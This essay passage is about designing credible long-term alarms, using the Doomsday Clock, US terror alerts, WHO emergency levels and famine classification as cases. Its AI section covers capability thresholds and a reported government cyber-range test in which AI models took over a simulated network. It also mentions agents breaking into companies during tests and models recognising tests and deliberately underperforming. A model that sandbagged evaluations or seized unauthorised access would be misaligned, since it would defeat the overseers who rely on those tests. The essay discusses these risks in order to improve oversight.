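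Vuori distinguishes the scientists' arguments, which appealed to reason, from the Clock, which worked on people's feelings. He doubts that an image could turn something into a security issue without words to fix its meaning, unless institutions already treated it as one. This seems right, and it helps explain why the Clock has been easier to understand on nuclear war than on its newer subjects. Governments had departments, treaties and bunkers for nuclear war long before most people had seen the Clock. On the newer subjects, the Clock depends much more on the accompanying text, which most people never read.

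The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the Doomsday Clock has never produced radical change. The record supports him, although it can't rule out smaller effects. The hand moved away from midnight after the arms control treaties of 1963, 1972 and 1991, so those moves can't have caused the treaties. The better argument for the Clock's influence is that its moves toward midnight kept the danger in the news and helped treaties win domestic support. To test that, someone would have to find officials who mentioned the Clock in private papers, where they had nothing to gain from quoting it.

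In March 2025 the Bulletin published a study by Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig that looked for an effect on health instead, comparing the Clock's settings with death rates and mental health. Smaglik reports in *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* that when the hand was closer to midnight, death rates from suicide, accidents, alcohol and drug abuse, and Alzheimer's disease were higher, while those from cancer, HIV and diabetes were lower.

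Correlations with the Doomsday Clock don't show that it causes suicide, just as they don't show that it prevents cancer. The hand has moved almost entirely towards midnight since 1992, so it will correlate with anything else that has risen or fallen steadily over the same years, including better HIV drugs and an ageing population. In a Mass General Brigham press release, Sinclair called the work "a first step, with the inherent limitations thereof". A better next step would be to show the new setting to a randomly chosen half of a large sample each January, then ask everyone some weeks later how they were sleeping, how worried they felt and whether they had contacted a politician.

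## How could an alarm be built to stay credible for decades?

An experiment like that might show whether the Clock affects people, but not how to build an alarm they would still have good reason to believe 30 years later. The best evidence on how to design one comes from alarms for terrorism, epidemics and famine. Governments and international agencies have written rules for these alarms and sometimes had to rewrite them. But these dangers recur often, unlike nuclear war or an AI takeover, and none of the alarm systems has yet lasted a third as long as the Clock.

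### Stuck on yellow

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorism risk, from green for low to red for severe. The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen traced its decline in *Color Bind* (2007). The directive that created the scale did not say what evidence each colour required, although a government plan from the year before had specified which intelligence would trigger each level of alert. By mid-2007 the level had risen to orange eight times and had never fallen below yellow. Breaking up a terrorist cell was never the reason an orange alert ended.

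People noticed the colours but did little about them. In 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current level, but only 9% said they had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Phoenix police put officers on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert but responded less drastically to later ones. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought the increases in the alert level were at least partly political. They had some grounds for this. In February 2003 officials had lowered the level to leave room to raise it when the Iraq war began, and President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points on average after major terror warnings.

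The Department of Homeland Security tried to fix the system with a stricter rule. From September 2003, it would raise the alert level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". Less than two years later, after the London bombings, it raised the level for public transport even though its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. It lowered the level a month later because there were no specific threats.

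Shapiro and Cohen also point out that an alert that scares off the attackers looks like a false alarm and damages trust in the same way. Stricter rules can't remove this problem. Officials can announce that they prevented an attack, but they would have a motive to say so even if they hadn't.

A task force set up in 2009 wanted major reform but disagreed over whether to keep any of the old system, according to the blog Security Debrief. In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats. In each alert, officials would summarise the threat and classify it as imminent or only elevated, according to the White House's *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011). Each alert would also have an expiry date, and officials would have to publish any extension in the same way as the original alert, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory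 System (NTAS)*.

Under these rules, there was normally no alert in force, and every alert ended automatically. But *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis (Grossman, 2015), found that the government had issued no alerts in the new system's first four years. The system therefore missed the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. In December 2015 the department added general bulletins as an intermediate level, according to Surf Wiki's *National Terrorism Advisory System*. Officials who are worried but have no specific plot to report evidently want a way to say so, and a design without one probably won't last.

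### One alarm for every outbreak

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), advised by a committee of experts, can declare an outbreak a public health emergency of international concern. Until recently, the only choice was to declare one or not. In *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues describe the pressures this creates. WHO hesitates because it fears being accused of overreacting, and governments lobby against declarations that could hurt their trade.

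Governments can also ignore a declaration. Many did too little after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020. In March the director-general called it a "pandemic", a word with no legal force at the time, and people treated that as the real alarm.

Several governments, along with the director-general, have suggested adding an amber level below the full emergency. Wenham and colleagues argue against it, partly because the American colours spent their last five years on yellow and never went down to green. They expect that outbreaks would get stuck on amber, and that the pressure against moving to red would be even stronger than the present pressure against declaring. The chair of a committee reviewing the rules was also unsure that countries would act earlier, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*

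In 2024 governments agreed to add an alarm level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing ones. According to the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, the change became binding in September 2025, except on the United States, which rejected it.

WHO used this distinction in 2026. On 17 May the director-general declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency and said in the same statement that it was not a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The expert committee met two days later and agreed on both points (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In August the committee reviewed the Congolese epidemic, and WHO kept both decisions. The new level lets WHO raise an alarm and limit it at the same time, which the Doomsday Clock's board can't do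 because its clock has only one hand.

But adding a top level to an alarm does not make it come earlier. WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024, although the virus had circulated in Africa for over 50 years. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*, reports an independent panel's account of the second emergency. By 2023 cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024", said Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report.

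### The strict definition of famine

UN agencies, governments and charities grade hunger on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). IPC (2024) gives three conditions for famine, the highest phase. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in 10,000 must be dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. With clear evidence for only two of these, analysts can still classify a famine if they judge that the third has probably been met.

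Nobody can use the famine classification without an independent review. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) says that a committee led by four to six outside experts examines the evidence, usually within two to three weeks, and publishes its report. In May 2024 the committee declined to endorse an analysis of northern Gaza by FEWS NET, itself an early warning network, because the evidence was too uncertain, according to the World Peace Foundation (2024).

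This makes the alarm very selective. The IPC counted only four confirmed famines between 2011 and October 2024. When the committee found famine in part of Gaza in August 2025, it could show that it had been restrained, since four of its five reviews there had not put malnutrition in the highest phase.

Even so, people can dispute whether a fixed threshold has been met, because someone has to decide how to measure it. Israel's government rejected the finding, and one disputed point was how to measure malnutrition. No one had managed to run a representative household survey during the war, so the committee used screening data on the circumference of children's upper arms. This method finds fewer malnourished children than comparing weight with height, so the committee applied a threshold of 15% instead of 30%. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review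 Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defends the choice with nine surveys from the region, in which malnutrition rates by weight and height were 1.9 times the rates by arm circumference. By that ratio, 30% corresponds to 15.8%, so the committee's threshold was about right, though slightly easier to reach.

Strict rules also make the alarm late. IPC admits that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. Its death-rate threshold is two per 10,000 people a day, or 100 deaths a day in an area with 500,000 people, so at least 1,400 people would die there during a two-week review. Researchers argue in the Lancet that the threshold was meant for rural Africa and can miss famine in middle-income cities, according to *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, 2026). A city with decent hospitals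 normally has a low death rate, so conditions have to get much worse before it reaches the threshold. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* mentions falling birth weights as an earlier sign.

The famine scale also has a way to withdraw a warning. In September 2026 IPC warned that displaced people around Baidoa, in Somalia, could face famine in a worst case of severe flooding. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) explains that it withdrew the warning in November because the worst case had not happened. It kept the area in the second-highest phase, so readers knew that people there were still in serious trouble.

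### Separate readings, triggers and an all-clear

The Bulletin could borrow several of these rules. The easiest would be to publish separate readings for nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI, so that a good arms control treaty could move the nuclear reading back regardless of changes in the climate. Shapiro and Cohen show why specific alerts help. If an alert covers $N$ equally likely targets, each target's chance of being hit is the chance of an attack divided by $N$, so a vague alert gives nobody much reason to act. Israel issued 578 specific terror warnings in 2005, which would have overwhelmed people if each had applied to the whole country.

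Several dials would be harder to remember than one. They could also hide the connections between dangers, which Kennette Benedict stresses, but the board can explain those connections in its statement.

Each reading could then have triggers, observable conditions that oblige the board to move it. A nuclear test might move the nuclear reading forward, and a new treaty limiting American and Russian warheads might move it back. The Clock came close to following such a rule for decades, and triggers would put it in writing. But nobody can list every important event in advance. A list written in 2015 would probably not have included AI agents that break into companies during tests. The board should therefore be free to move a reading without a trigger, or to leave it in place when a trigger has been met, as long as it publishes its reasons.

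An alarm needs a rule for ending it, because a cautious board will always find a reason to wait. Every forward move of the clock hand could expire after five years unless the board published fresh evidence for keeping it. The hand would then return towards its earlier position by default, so the board would have to justify keeping it forward as well as moving it. The board might let an alarm lapse while the danger remained, or renew every alarm by routine. Routine renewal seems more likely, but it would still give critics a dated argument to check.

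### Scoring the January 2020 statement

The public could check an alarm's accuracy if it included probabilities that specific events would happen by specific dates. In January 2020 the Bulletin's board moved the Doomsday Clock to 100 seconds to midnight, citing concerns that included North Korea's nuclear programme and the decay of arms control. It could have given probabilities that New START would expire in February 2021, that North Korea would test a nuclear weapon, and that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory.

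The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. With $f$ for the probability given to an event, $o$ for the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) and $N$ for the number of forecasts,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The board gave no probabilities, so the table compares three imaginary forecasters.

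| Event | Did it happen? | Measured | Alarmist | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START lapses in February 2021 | No, the two governments extended it | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| The United States leaves Open Skies by the end of 2020 | Yes | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by the end of 2020 | No | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.20** | **0.44** | **0.23** |

The alarmist was nearly certain of the one bad event that happened but still did much worse than someone who said 50% each time. The measured forecaster beat the complacent one only narrowly, and three questions are too few to show that this was more than luck. If the measured forecaster's probabilities were exactly right and the events were unrelated, it would take about 30 questions for the expected gap between the two to reach twice its standard error. That would take a decade at three forecasts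 a year, or three years at ten a year.

Rode and Fischbeck, who studied failed predictions of climate apocalypse, likewise advise scientists to build credibility with smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner. *False Alarms and Near Misses* similarly recommends that weather agencies publish their false alarm ratios and be open with the public about what the agencies don't know.

Someone who scores well at predicting treaties may still know little about the chance of nuclear war. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-term questions was almost no help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust. The scored questions should therefore be as close as possible to the steps by which a catastrophe would happen. Outsiders should choose the questions, because forecasters could pick easy ones.

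The other weakness is that a forecast can change what happens. The IPC Famine Review Committee says people should consider a projection "effective, rather than inaccurate" if it prompted action that prevented the famine. This is reasonable, but anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen could say the same. Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. The committee's projections for Gaza depended largely on the fighting and the volume of supplies, both of which outsiders can observe. The committee describes a repeated cycle in which malnutrition rose when supplies were restricted, an alert followed, more food came in and malnutrition eased. If a board said "30% if the treaty lapses, 10% if it survives", people could notice if it was wrong.

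### Who decides and who speaks

IPC analysts classify areas but leave the public declaration of famine to governments or international agencies. The Clock's board sets the time, but it also speaks to the press and recommends policies, so anyone who dislikes the policies has a reason to distrust the setting. The Bulletin could have a panel that makes no recommendations set the Clock, and leave campaigning to others.

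Wenham and colleagues worry that tying WHO's declarations to indicators would turn them into a technical tool with less political weight as a "normative alarm". That is a real drawback for WHO, which needs governments to feel obliged to help. It seems smaller for the Bulletin, whose campaigners could still quote the panel and would probably be more persuasive if they hadn't set the reading themselves.

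Publishing dissent would also help. The Bank of England's interest rate committee publishes how each of its nine members voted, so people can see whether a decision was close. The public would learn more from a report that the Clock's board had divided 10 to 8 than from a move of four seconds. Published dissents could also reveal neglected options, as one might have done in 1976 for the proposal to store the swine flu vaccine. Opponents would quote the dissenters, and some members might perform for the public. But people already know that experts disagree about AI, so a show of unanimity would hardly be credible anyway.

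Rotating the members makes it easier to correct old mistakes, because newcomers can lower an alarm without admitting that they were wrong to raise it. But rotation is a particular problem for the Clock, because each setting is a comparison with the year before. New members may not know how their predecessors made that judgment, so the standards of a board full of newcomers could easily drift. To guard against this, a separate panel could make its own setting from scratch every five years, before learning what the board had chosen. A large gap between the two settings would suggest that small errors had accumulated.

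None of this proves to the public that the experts are right. Shapiro and Cohen rely instead on research into "procedural fairness", which finds that people who can't tell whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to accept its decisions if its procedure seems fair. The public likewise can't tell whether experts on extinction risk are trustworthy.

### Tripwires for AI

AI companies already have something like triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for dangerous capabilities. A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

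Outsiders can test the claims behind an alarm. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's network unaided in every completed run, which the institute says supports OpenAI's rating of both as Critical. The network had no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could take over a well-guarded company's network. It is still much better evidence than a signed warning, because the institute has no models to sell and others can dispute its account of what happened.

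The tests also show how quickly an AI gauge can reach the top of its scale. A model had first compromised the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. An alarm based on these two networks would have gone from bottom to top in eight months, and its operators would then have had the Clock's problem of being unable to raise it further.

Like IMD's AI Safety Clock, a capability threshold leaves out how well people can control AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available, and the public can't tell from a rating of Critical whether the safeguards are good enough. A better alarm would report capability and control separately, alongside what experts expect. These triggers are only illustrations.

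| Reading | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to attack computers | A model takes over a test network that has active defenders | New models fail on updated networks for a year |
| Human control | A model in normal use gains access nobody authorised and keeps it for a week | Outside monitors find no such case for two years |
| Expert forecasts | The median chance of a catastrophe by a fixed date doubles | It halves |

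The middle row is closest to what Paul Christiano fears. The incidents of summer 2026 probably wouldn't have met its trigger, because they happened during tests, but they would have been a good reason to forecast it. Christiano and his critics could each say how likely they think the trigger is to be met by the end of 2027. Their answers would be tested well before his three-year forecast runs out.

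For the last row, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already provides dated probabilities. The panellists disagree a lot, so the range of their forecasts should appear next to the median. The organisers would also have to keep the wording of the questions fixed for years, because answers can depend heavily on a question's format.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because AI companies keep much of their evidence to themselves. Shapiro and Cohen faced the same difficulty with intelligence about terrorists. They wanted the government to agree with states and industries in advance which evidence would justify each protective measure, with more proof required for more expensive ones. Anyone asked to take a costly step could then infer that the evidence was strong without seeing it. An AI company could similarly commit to halting a training run if it found certain evidence. Outsiders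 who saw the run halt would learn that the company had found that evidence, and the lost revenue would make the halt a costly signal.

### Can thresholds be gamed, moved or ignored?

One objection is that people with something to lose will get round the rules. An army can make a famine harder to classify by keeping survey teams out. Wenham and colleagues note that the IPC scale was never activated in Venezuela because the data weren't available. AI developers could train their models on the tests, and a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

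Thresholds can also change. The Department of Homeland Security abandoned its 2003 standard within two years. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable in a race, but it could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

The worst failure is that a threshold may be crossed and nobody acts. According to IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur was already above the famine threshold in October 2026, while an IPC alert described a growing risk of famine. The alert was consistent with the rules, because that threshold was only one of three, but it didn't help the children. Wenham and colleagues also point out that in Somalia in 2011 the lower phases made an emergency look normal, and inaction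 continued until the word "famine" was used.

These are good reasons not to expect much action from a trigger alone. Wenham and colleagues suggest tying health emergency declarations to funding or to mandatory meetings of bodies such as the UN Security Council, though they admit that nobody has comprehensive data on what governments do after a declaration. The Bulletin can't oblige governments to act.

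But a trigger can still make the warner more credible, even if governments ignore it. Shapiro and Cohen could show that the Department of Homeland Security had broken its rule only because the department had set one. The Doomsday Clock has no such rule, so critics can't prove that its board moves the clock inconsistently, and the board can't prove that it doesn't. If a company or a board quietly weakens a published threshold, outsiders can compare the old and new versions.

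### Keeping the metaphor

The Bulletin would probably answer that a clock reaches people who would never read a table of probabilities, and this is largely true. Journalists around the world report the clock's setting every January, and hardly any would report a Brier score. The response to the word "pandemic" in March 2020 also supports this argument.

Reaching people isn't enough, though. Most Americans knew the terror-alert colour, but few acted on it. The Bulletin can also use both a picture and numbers, since a simple recommendation and a probability worked well together in Bolton and Katok's experiment.

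After COVID-19, governments took the word people had responded to, "pandemic", and made "pandemic emergency" a legal category with published criteria, so that WHO could also say when an epidemic did not qualify. The Bulletin could do the same with its clock by keeping the hand on the cover and publishing a rule for how the separate readings move it in either direction.
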